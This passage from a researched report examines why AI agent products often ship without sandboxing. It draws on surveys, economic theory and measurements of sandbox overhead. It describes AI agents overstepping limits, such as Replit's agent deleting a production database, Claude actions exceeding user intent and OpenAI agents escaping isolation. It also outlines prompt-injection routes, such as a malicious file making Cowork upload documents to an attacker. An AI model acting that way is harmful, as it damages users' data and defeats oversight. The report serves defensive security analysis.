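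They found many more defences in OpenClaw than in either of those products. It had allowlists for people, tools and plugins, and it could run tools, browsers and whole sessions in containers. Its developers had announced formal verification, a mathematical check that a design has certain properties, but the repository containing that work had disappeared by the time of the review. However, the main session ran outside the sandbox by default and typically had all the privileges of the user who had installed OpenClaw.

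An indirect prompt injection could arrive in a file, a photo or a web search result. The researchers argue that an injected instruction could switch off OpenClaw's protections one by one, because OpenClaw can edit its own code and settings. On a computer that allows administrator commands without a password, it could also change users' passwords and keep control of the machine. They present this attack as theoretical and did not demonstrate it. They also don't think more allowlists are an easy answer. OpenClaw's rules apply at four levels (the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool), and the precedence between them is complicated. Users can therefore write a valid policy that permits something they meant to forbid, and an automatic audit may miss the mistake.

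The default had not changed by September 2026. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that sandboxing is off and that commands run on the host without prompts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this default, calling unprompted commands "intentional UX" (user experience). The default setup assumes one trusted operator, and people who do not trust each other should run separate copies. Under this model, the maintainers close reports of prompt injection unless the injection also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox.

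OpenClaw's maintainers have some reason to be impatient with security reports. They counted 109 reports labelled critical and closed 95 of them as invalid, including some that only pointed out that the agent can run commands, which it is built to do. But they judged the reports by the project's own definition of a vulnerability. The trust model also deals mainly with who may send the assistant messages, whereas an indirect injection can come from a web page that the trusted operator asked it to read. The same document advises users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage. With the sandbox off, an injected command can do whatever the operator's account can do.

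OpenClaw's sandbox is fairly strict once someone turns it on. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the standard container has no network access and, by default, uses a separate workspace instead of the agent's usual files. As a result, installing a software package inside it fails until the user changes several settings. When OpenClaw released version 2.0 in August 2026, it described easier installation as the starting point and said it had removed much of the configuration from the initial setup, but users who want isolation still have to configure it.

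### The case for ready-made sandboxes

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that agents have become too complicated for typical developers and users to secure. They criticise developers who leave security to vague instructions in a prompt or to end users who cannot judge the risks. They want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call to another program, rather than only telling developers to build securely.

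Products of this kind already exist. E2B, which hosts sandboxes, offers one with OpenClaw preinstalled that developers can create with a single function call. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) recommends the company's own NemoClaw, which allows network access to a few services by default and lets an operator approve others. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, but Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* instructs users to turn it on and notes that file tools and MCP servers run outside it.

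A ready-made sandbox, with a hardened container, no leftover data, no persistent storage and a closed network, would have fixed most of the problems the testers found in the agent-building platform. Customers' code there did not need to reach the provider's internal addresses. The issue assistant is harder to fix this way because the sandbox's supplier can't know which of the stored repositories belongs to the issue under repair. The assistant's developers would have to pass that information to the access controls. Eykholt and colleagues therefore recommend adding access rules that take account of the user, the repository's owner and the current task. OpenClaw's developers already had a working sandbox and chose to leave it off by default, so easier tools alone would not have changed that choice.

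## Surveys and economic explanations: why isolation was left out

OpenClaw's maintainers had a working sandbox but shipped it switched off, and the two teams that IBM's testers interviewed had relied on other protections. Three products are too few to explain why so much other software also lacks isolation, and at least five explanations are plausible. Developers may not have known about the risk. They may have been hurrying to release before a competitor did. Isolation may have been too much trouble. They may have trusted the model, or the person approving its actions, to stop anything harmful. Or they may have reasonably decided that an early release was worth some extra risk.

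More than one of these explanations can be true of the same product, and the people deciding are in very different positions. A vendor that adds a model to an office suite decides for millions of customers, while a programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop decides mostly for one machine. Most of the survey evidence comes from programmers, and researchers seem to have asked few builders of integrations why they left isolation out. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organizations. The interview guide covered six areas, including team communication and developers' skills, but none was specifically about security.

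### Warnings already in public

Vendors' ignorance of the problem is the easiest explanation to test, because the warnings are dated. Preamble privately warned OpenAI in May 2022. Greshake and colleagues reported indirect prompt injection to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, though they were unsure whether it was a new discovery, since people already knew that prompts could steer a model. The largest vendors therefore knew about the problem early in the race to release products.

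Official advice followed within the year. In November 2023, cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries published guidelines for secure AI development, telling developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and its partners advised organizations to run models in hardened containers or virtual machines and to set firewalls to allow only approved connections. *SecAlign* (2024) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection as the top threat to applications built on language models. OWASP kept it there in its 2025 list. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Microsoft's security response team now recommends isolating untrusted inputs and using fixed rules to block outgoing connections.

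A developer could have read all this and still isolated the wrong thing. The 2024 advice concerned the environment in which the model runs. A company that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic has no such environment, so its developers might have concluded that the advice didn't apply to them, even though they needed to confine the tools on their own server. OWASP's ranking shows that injection is serious, but a developer could respond by filtering prompts without changing the network.

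Some evidence also suggests that good advice did not reach individual developers. The developers studied in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) had no formal guidance on managing the security risks of coding assistants, and little help from the tools. Some invented their own precautions, such as restricting the agent's permissions or writing configuration files to constrain it. The researchers judged these precautions effective, but the less experienced participants mostly did not use them. Ignorance seems to be part of the explanation for this group, but it is a poor explanation for Microsoft or OpenAI.

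### Sixty-eight users of coding agents

Prasakis (2026) asked the most direct question about sandboxes, in a small survey reported in *SideKernel*. Prasakis was designing a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers and wanted to know what put people off the existing ones. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Among those 68, 26 (38.2 percent) currently ran their agent in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5 percent) never had. Those 35 could give more than one reason for this.

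| Reason for never using a sandbox | Respondents (of 35) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
| Knew of no good options | 11 | 31.4% |
| Security benefit did not seem worth the effort | 9 | 25.7% |
| Agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient | 7 | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

The most common answer, that respondents had never considered a sandbox, does not show that they were unaware of the risk, though they may have been. Prasakis did not ask what they knew about prompt injection, and someone may know that an agent can be hijacked without ever having thought of installing a sandbox on a laptop. Respondents who thought the benefit not worth the effort had at least weighed the two, but they were less than half as numerous as those who had never considered a sandbox. If that pattern held more widely, most missing sandboxes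 would not result from a decision, which would weaken the explanation that leaving them out is a calculated bet.

The seven people who relied on built-in sandboxing make the headline figure harder to interpret. Some may have had adequate isolation without counting it as a separate environment. Others may have had none, because Claude Code, which 87 percent of the agent users had, leaves its sandbox off until the user enables it. The survey has no question that separates these cases.

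Prasakis recruited through professional contacts, a Zurich startup community and student forums at Georgia Tech, and treats the results as anecdotal. Even in a random sample of 68, the 38.2 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 11 or 12 percentage points. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects real adoption to be much lower. That seems right, but it is harder to say how the skew affects the reasons respondents gave, because Prasakis does not break down the answers by profession and the security workers may mostly have been among the sandbox users.

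### The trouble of setting one up

People who had tried a sandbox complained about it. Of the 33 current and former users in the same survey, eight had to set everything up again, including their tools and logins. Another eight found it hard to get networking to work, and seven had trouble sharing files with the rest of the computer. Six of the seven people who had given up said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Nine of the 26 current users, however, reported no significant difficulties.

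Inconvenience therefore explains why people stop using a sandbox better than it explains why others never start. Only four of the 35 people who had never used one said they had looked into it and found it too difficult. Most of the ready-made sandboxes that Prasakis lists appeared within about a year of the study, and Docker released its version for coding agents only in January 2026. Developers in 2023 had containers and virtual machines, but they had to do much more of the setup themselves.

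A developer also has to choose a default for all users. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, contrast two coding agents. Aider has no sandbox, so it doesn't obstruct the user, while Codex works in a container without network access, which is safer but can obstruct ordinary tasks. They found no product that could both widen and narrow an agent's access sensibly as the work changed. Access tends to grow because users click "always allow" and nothing later revokes the permission.

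Vendors faced the same choice long before language models. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson noted that Windows NT's access controls were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges. He attributed this to commercial incentives. An operating system becomes valuable when other companies write programs for it, and compulsory security makes those programs harder to write. A supplier competing for developers therefore has a reason to make security optional and leave its administration to users. The same reasoning fits agent frameworks fairly well. If one library requires a working sandbox before its first demonstration will run and another doesn't, a developer comparing them will probably choose the second.

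### Relying on the person who clicks "approve"

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Fifteen asked the user to approve risky actions, 16 let users set limits such as permitted folders or network addresses, and 14 accepted written rules. None relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

Companies working independently had all kept a human involved, and Wang and colleagues infer that this was probably because experience had shown human judgement to be more reliable than the automated alternatives. They may be right, but an approval prompt is also easy to build, and it moves the decision, and perhaps the blame, to the user. Wang and colleagues' counts don't show which of these motives mattered. They also don't show that prompts replaced isolation, since the same product can have both.

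Users find the permission prompts tiring. In Claude Code, a single request to reorganize a program's login code can trigger dozens of them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported.

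These users were cautious. Three-quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests, and 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But that rule depends on a mechanism to enforce it. Without a sandbox, a script that the user approves for a harmless purpose can usually open any file the user can, including those the user meant to keep private. The prompt shows the name of the command, so the user has to guess what it will do.

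Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond its task. Participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked even less of this overreach than those who approved actions one at a time. Human attention seems to be a poor substitute for a technical boundary under either method.

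People also treat permission prompts differently when the agent runs in a sandbox. In the survey, 82.2 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and several interviewees said they paid less attention there. This is sensible if the sandbox keeps the agent away from anything important, but less so if the agent can still open the user's email, as it could in the remote-browser product that Michael and Roesner tested.

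Trust can also build up across a whole organization. The security researcher Johann Rehberger calls this "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined for organizations that ignore a safety rule, get away with it, and gradually come to treat the violation as normal. Commentators have partly blamed it for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a passage Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger argues that companies let a model's output trigger consequential actions, see that it usually goes well, and then become less careful or drop human review. He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

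Rehberger's logic is sound, because managers whose help desk assistant has answered ten thousand honest emails without incident still know almost nothing about how it will handle the first hostile one. But his account of what companies did is an analogy, and nobody appears to have followed a set of companies over time to see whether their safeguards slipped. The third of practitioners who grew less careful lend the theory some support, but they are individuals and the theory is about institutions. It also explains why companies might relax their safeguards much better than why they would first release a product without them.

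### What companies report about themselves

Two large surveys cover companies. Neither included a question about sandboxes or network segmentation, so they bear on isolation only indirectly.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64 percent of organizations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them, up from 37 percent in the 2025 survey. Forty percent reviewed their tools periodically and 24 percent did so once. AB magazine (2026) describes the 804 respondents as executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector in 92 countries. A "process" could mean anything from a penetration test to a questionnaire sent to the supplier.

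The same survey gives some evidence against the theory that company leaders did not know about the risk. Eighty-seven percent of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, while 36 percent had no process for checking AI tools. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23 percent saw the risk growing but had no such process. The World Economic Forum blames a market in which the drive for new features often outpaces security, though it did not ask respondents for their reasons.

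IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report is a vendor survey. The Ponemon Institute does the research, while IBM sponsors and publishes the report and sells some of the security products that come out well in it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reviewed the methodology and reports that the sample is not statistical and that the survey's researchers think it leans towards organizations with mature security programmes.

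In that sample, 21 percent reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13 percent a year earlier. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92 percent of the organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM (2025) used the previous year's figure, 97 percent, in a headline. Both percentages come from small groups, about 126 organizations in 2026 and fewer than 80 in 2025.

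The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Of all 602 organizations, 40 percent used access controls on their AI models and data, so 60 percent did not. If the two questions measured the same thing, then by a rough calculation about 51 percent of the organizations that had no AI breach lacked controls. The gap between 92 and 51 percent is consistent with access controls preventing some breaches. But people who have just suffered a breach are likely to describe their old controls as inadequate, especially if the question asked about "proper" controls.

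Access controls also differ from isolation. In IBM's report they include role-based access and multifactor authentication, which mostly govern who may log in and what that person may do. A help desk could have both and still run an assistant with a database account that reads every record. The root causes IBM lists are more relevant to isolation, because they frequently included compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud systems, which concern the systems around the model more than the model itself.

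The two surveys differ on whether companies are becoming more careful. The World Economic Forum found a large increase in organizations checking AI tools, while Emerging Europe notes that the share with strict approval processes for AI deployments fell from 45 to 38 percent in IBM's data. Both trends could be real, because a strict approval process is more demanding than having some process of assessment, and IBM studied only companies that had been breached, with a different sample each year. Most likely, many companies have added a check, but fewer have given anyone the power to stop a launch.

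In its 2025 report, IBM also offered a motive, accusing organizations of neglecting security in their rush towards "do-it-now AI adoption" (quoted in American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*). Haste is IBM's interpretation of the published figures, which show what controls companies lacked.

### The race of early 2023

Better evidence of haste comes from inside the companies. On 18 January 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in a memo titled *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* that "it's showtime" and that every team had to perform better than the competition. The memo also announced job cuts. On its own, it is ordinary corporate encouragement.

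In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term simply because it started first, and that the lead is sometimes a matter of weeks. The New York Times reported the email that April in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, which was based on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of the two companies.

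According to the same article, two Google reviewers tried to stop the release of Bard, and Microsoft employees had raised similar concerns about a planned chatbot. Both companies released their products anyway, saying they had limited the initial release and built filters against harmful content. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, reported further signs of the same priorities.

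This is strong evidence that commercial pressure overrode internal objections, but weaker evidence that it caused sandboxes to be left out. The employees' recorded concerns were about false and dangerous statements, and ethics teams do not usually configure networks. No published document shows a manager at either company cutting isolation from a plan to save time. Still, isolation is an obvious thing to leave to be "fixed later", because a product without it looks the same in a demonstration.

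Microsoft's stated priorities did later change. CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft* reported that in 2024 Nadella told staff to put security ahead of new features. He did so after a critical government review of an earlier breach of Microsoft's cloud email, which did not involve language models. Outside scrutiny of the breach evidently led to a change that years of general warnings had not.

### Why a sensible company might leave isolation out

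Anderson's 2001 paper explains how a company can know about a risk, be able to reduce it, and still have little reason to do so. His central example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

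Security problems generally follow when the party able to protect a system does not suffer the loss. A shop's help desk is an example. The shop decides whether its assistant can read every customer's record, but if a record leaks, the customer receives the fraudulent phone calls. The shop may lose some business or pay a fine, but it probably doesn't bear the whole loss. Similarly, in IBM's test of the issue assistant, the person who tagged an issue was able to protect the system, but the owners of other repositories in the shared storage stood to suffer the loss.

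Anderson also explains why being first can be worth so much. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, it often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it costly to switch. Markets like this tend to have one or two winners, so it can be rational to ship early and get the product right by version 3. In a later paper with Tyler Moore, which TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes, Anderson added that developers had better tools and training than a decade earlier and could write more secure software, but had little economic incentive to do it.

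The first-mover argument applies to some integrations more than others. Schillace's reasoning fits a new platform for building agents, which still has to win customers. An office suite already has customers who would find it painful to leave, so its vendor should have had more time. A help-desk assistant gains little from other businesses using the same one. So the argument is weaker for many integrations than people seemed to think in 2023, although managers who believed in the race would have behaved the same way even if they were wrong.

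Buyers could correct all this by paying more for safer products, but they usually can't tell which products are safer. Anderson illustrates this with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A used-car market contains 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

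A company choosing between two email assistants is in much the same position. Both summarize messages equally well in a trial, and the buyer cannot see whether either runs its tools in a container with a closed network. The vendor that paid for isolation has higher costs but no advantage that the buyer can see. Independent certification might help, but Anderson found that vendors who paid for their own evaluations had a motive to shop around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Any pre-deployment check that consists mainly of asking the supplier whether the product is secure raises the same worry.

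This account fits the evidence better than ignorance does, because it allows for vendors that knew the danger and buyers that worried about it. But it is a theory about incentives, published two decades before these products, and it would also predict weak isolation at a company that lacked it only because nobody thought of it.

### The bet on speed

None of this shows that leaving isolation out was a mistake. In *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security*, an extended version of remarks from 2003, Andrew Odlyzko argued that people will always have to live with patched-up, frustrating security, but that useful technology can spread anyway. He recommended treating security as a speed bump that slows attacks until other protections can deal with them. For example, banks can reverse payments, companies keep backups, and police sometimes catch criminals.

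The argument is stronger for a new kind of product. In early 2023 nobody knew which integrations people would want, and work spent isolating a feature is wasted if its maker drops it after six months. Developers also learned from early releases what users needed, and they had to know this to decide what access an assistant should have. Customers benefited from having the tools sooner. The models also became much harder to inject, which removed some of the risk for companies that had put off isolation, without any work on their part. The damage was slow to arrive, too. As late as December 2025, after three years of warning about prompt injection, Willison was asking whether anyone would care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

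Someone who made this bet in 2023 on a mock-up, or on an assistant that could only draft text from public web pages, was probably right. But the argument concerns total benefits and costs, and a company compares only its own. Suppose that isolating an assistant would cost $50,000, including the cost of delay, and would prevent an expected $200,000 of losses. If the company would bear a fifth of those losses, it would be spending $50,000 to save itself $40,000, so it sensibly decides not to. Its customers are left with the other $160,000 of expected losses, which the $50,000 would have prevented.

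The figures are invented, and it is fair to object that customers also benefit from an early release. If the delay would cost them more than the remaining $150,000 of net benefit, everyone is better off without the sandbox. That is more plausible for a coding agent that saves its user hours every week than for a help desk that answers the same questions slightly faster. It also matters whether the people at risk agreed to the trade-off. A programmer who switches off a sandbox gets the convenience and takes on most of the risk by choice, but a person who emails a shop about a parcel never chose to have a language model connected to their record.

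Adding isolation later gets harder as a product succeeds, because customers come to rely on an assistant that can reach everything, and closing off access breaks something they use. Even when a sandbox exists, it may allow too much. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, and Wang and colleagues link the deletion to a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

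Odlyzko's speed bumps do not really support leaving isolation out, either. A closed network or a narrower database account is a speed bump because it is imperfect but keeps an attack small enough for other protections to work. His argument supports adding whatever partial isolation a team can manage with little effort before release, rather than spending years on a perfect design.

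## Measurements of what isolation costs and how well it holds

Odlyzko advises adding whatever isolation takes few resources, which requires knowing how much a sandbox takes. It uses computer time, and someone has to decide what it permits. Engineers have measured the computer time much better than the effort of deciding, and most of those who took the measurements were building their own sandbox.

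### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and send data. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a confined program can still use.

The lightest kind of isolation runs the program as an ordinary process and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. The process shares the host's kernel, files and installed software, except where a rule forbids it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's version, which uses macOS's built-in Seatbelt or bubblewrap on Linux. Shell commands and anything they start can change files only in the current project folder, and their network connections pass through a program outside the sandbox that checks the destination. Anthropic argues that the file and network limits depend on each other, because a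 hijacked agent could send out a private key if the network were open, or escape the sandbox and regain network access if its access to files were unrestricted.

A container gets its own file system, list of processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel. Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box* that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. This makes some programs slower, and a few may not work.

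A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and shares only the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. Amazon uses one such system, Firecracker, to run its customers' code.

This order of strength is approximate. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt, because its rank depends on the assumed attacker.

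### The computer time

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured a sandbox of the lightest kind. The kernel enforces Sandlock's fixed rules, such as which folders a program may write to. A supervising program handles decisions that depend on circumstances, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular host. On a six-core workstation, a command that prints a line of text took about 5 milliseconds longer in Sandlock than without it.

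They also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, and sent it 100,000 requests from 50 simulated clients. Redis handled about 75,200 writes per second in Sandlock and 75,500 on the bare machine, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In a Docker container, it ran at about 76 percent of the bare machine's speed. Docker's slowdown depends on the workload, and it matched the bare machine in another test that sent small messages back and forth. Sandlock was slower in that test because its supervisor had to handle each message, which raised the round trip from 20 to 55 millionths of a second. That delay would be unnoticeable in a call to a language model, which takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

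Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, call their evaluation of it preliminary. Sandlock enforced its rules in all ten of their checks, but they did not report attacking it. They exclude kernel bugs from the threats it is meant to withstand, and recommend a microVM where mutually hostile customers share a machine.

The figures for stronger sandboxes come from different computers, and those for virtual machines are second-hand. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated gVisor's start-up time in *Readie* while building a faster sandbox service. Uchibeke (2026) gives a figure for E2B's microVMs in *Before the Tool Call*.

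| Sandbox | Start-up time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (restricted process) | About 6 ms, including the command | Wang and Zheng's measurement |
| Docker (container) | About 260 ms | Wang and Zheng's measurement, 44 times Sandlock's |
| gVisor (container with a second kernel) | About 320 ms | Sivaraman and colleagues' estimate from 50 restored sandboxes |
| Firecracker (microVM) | Low hundreds of ms | Ghosh, citing a 2020 paper by Firecracker's developers |
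| E2B (hosted microVM) | About 150 ms | Uchibeke, with no test described |

These numbers can't be used to tell whether a microVM starts faster than a container, but all of them are well under half a second. Start-up time matters most for coding agents, which may run dozens of short commands a minute. An agent that ran thirty commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, would spend about eight seconds of every minute waiting for containers to start. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids nearly all of that wait, but changes made by one command can then affect later ones.

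### Filling the sandbox

An agent that analyses data needs large software packages in its sandbox. Sivaraman and colleagues started a container with three common packages on a machine that had no copy of the container's files, and it was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 of those seconds, while starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1. A developer whose laptop already has the packages would avoid the download by running the agent unconfined. Sandboxes may therefore have a reputation for slowness because of the download rather than the isolation itself.

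Preparing packages in advance helps, but an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. In 30.8 percent of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. Readie therefore stores a few dozen snapshots of a sandbox's memory, each with a different set of packages already loaded, and picks the one that best suits the code. On 1,084 data-analysis tasks, this cut total set-up time from 1.23 hours to 0.14 and total running time from 4.40 hours to 3.35.

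Set-up took 28 percent of the running time in the ordinary sandboxes. Users would notice a smaller share, because the researchers replayed code that a model had already written and so left out the time the model spent writing it. The share may also be smaller for other tasks, since data analysis needs unusually large packages. A help desk's program for converting PDF attachments, for example, is the same every day, so its container can stay ready.

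### Isolation that needs more model calls

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tested a design with higher overhead that isolates an assistant's apps from one another. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads the descriptions and data of every app in a single prompt, so a malicious email can influence what the assistant does with the user's cloud storage. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance and memory. A central hub passes requests between apps and asks the user's permission.

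The researchers compared IsolateGPT with an assistant that had the same features but no isolation, using GPT-4 for both. IsolateGPT added less than 30 percent to the response time for 78 of 103 queries. Much of that result comes from easy queries, since 62 of the 103 needed one app or none. Queries using one app took 39 seconds on average with IsolateGPT and 32 without isolation. Those using several took 65 seconds instead of 30, and the two that needed at least ten apps took 127 instead of 58. In a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as the ordinary assistant. The two systems answered the same number of app queries correctly.

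For queries using several apps, nearly all the extra time went on planning and retrieving stored information, mostly by the apps' separate models, so a faster sandbox would not have reduced it. The prototype also started every app from scratch, which a finished product could avoid. Models have become much cheaper and faster since 2024, so the same design would cost less and run faster today, but it would still make more model calls than an assistant without isolation. The timing tests granted every permission automatically, so they left out the time a person would take to read and answer the requests.

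### The work of deciding what to permit

A coding agent needs the network to install a package but usually not to run the tests afterwards. Wang and Zheng note that a single fixed rule cannot fit both steps. Blocking the network makes the installation fail, while allowing it gives the tests access they don't need. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability. Pirch and colleagues similarly concluded that running the four agents they examined securely took detailed knowledge of the system.

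Nobody seems to have timed this work. In the nearest thing to a measurement, Prasakis ran 23 tests of whether sandboxes for Apple computers had a built-in way to do ordinary tasks, such as copying in a file or keeping installed software after a restart. Docker's sandbox for coding agents and Prasakis's own SideKernel each passed 19, and three others each passed 12. Those three also made users list in advance any network ports they wanted to open, which is awkward for developers who don't yet know which ones they need. The tests favour SideKernel because Prasakis based both on complaints from the same small survey. Still, the spread in scores suggests that much of the awkwardness comes from particular products and that better design can remove it.

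### Why people stop reading approval prompts

A product can ask the user to approve each action, as Claude Code originally did, instead of setting rules in advance. Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and the rate had risen to 97 percent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

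Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, but that does not obviously explain why they refused less often after seeing more prompts.

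The decline makes sense because almost every prompt concerns something harmless, so reading it carefully rarely changes the answer, and each prompt interrupts the work. People still read when a question seems worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had avoided prompts, either by using a mode that skips them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

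A sandbox can reduce how often an agent asks for permission, because an agent that cannot leave the project folder or open new connections has fewer actions that need approval. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent, but it does not explain how it made the comparison, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even a much smaller reduction would suggest that isolation can make an agent more convenient to use in some ways.

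In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89 percent of the commands from the experiment. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one, although it is tempting to use alone because it needs almost no configuration.

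### Coding agents, document assistants and browser agents

A coding agent probably needs the most configuration of these three products. It runs new commands all day and uses package sites, code repositories and the developer's logins. Its users can at least understand many of the decisions, which is why Anthropic thought approval prompts were workable for Claude Code at first.

Anthropic did not expect users of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, to judge shell commands, so it ran the first version entirely in a virtual machine. The virtual machine had access to Cowork's settings and one folder the user had selected, but not to the user's login credentials. An assistant that edits documents can do most of its work within those limits, so the user mainly has to choose a folder and decide whether the agent may change or delete files there.

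The virtual machine caused problems that a speed test would not measure. When it failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the program that runs the model's loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

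A browser agent is the hardest to isolate because it needs the open web. An allowlist that covered every site a user might want would permit almost everything. A research system called ceLLMate limits what the agent can do on a site as well as which sites it can reach. It uses a map of each website to work out what a request would do, and blocks requests that the policy does not allow. According to Uchibeke, whose company builds authorization software for agents, ceLLMate added 7 to 15 percent to response times and blocked all 12 attacks in a test. That delay is tolerable, but someone has to produce and update a map for every site.

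### How often sandboxes fail, and which parts

In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (October 2026), Smalley reported that researchers had found a flaw in the network filter of a widely used sandbox, but that no one was known to have exploited it. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems. Prasakis cites this incident to show how hard it is to contain powerful agents.

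These cases show that sandboxes fail but not how often, since nobody has counted the attacks that sandboxes stopped. Anthropic's account of its own products is more useful for learning which parts fail. The hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux kernel's system-call filter all held up, and the flaws were in software that Anthropic had written around them. The account is self-reported and covers only failures that someone noticed, but it fits the earlier evidence, in which researchers escaped PandasAI's home-made sandbox and IBM's testers got past a home-made command filter.

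In one of Anthropic's cases, Cowork's network filter had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. The filter checked only where the data was going, and a stronger virtual machine would not have prevented the upload. Anthropic fixed the flaw by also checking whose account each request used. Ghosh's Tracekit Box gives its microVM no network card and sends every connection through a checkpoint on the host. It also restricts only which hosts an agent may contact, not what the agent sends them.

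### What an imperfect sandbox is worth

Slowness is a poor reason to leave isolation out of most integrations. A help desk assistant whose tools contact the same database and mail server every day would lose a fraction of a second at most and need only a short allowlist. The complaint that isolation is awkward is fairer for coding agents, whose needs change from one step to the next, and for browser agents.

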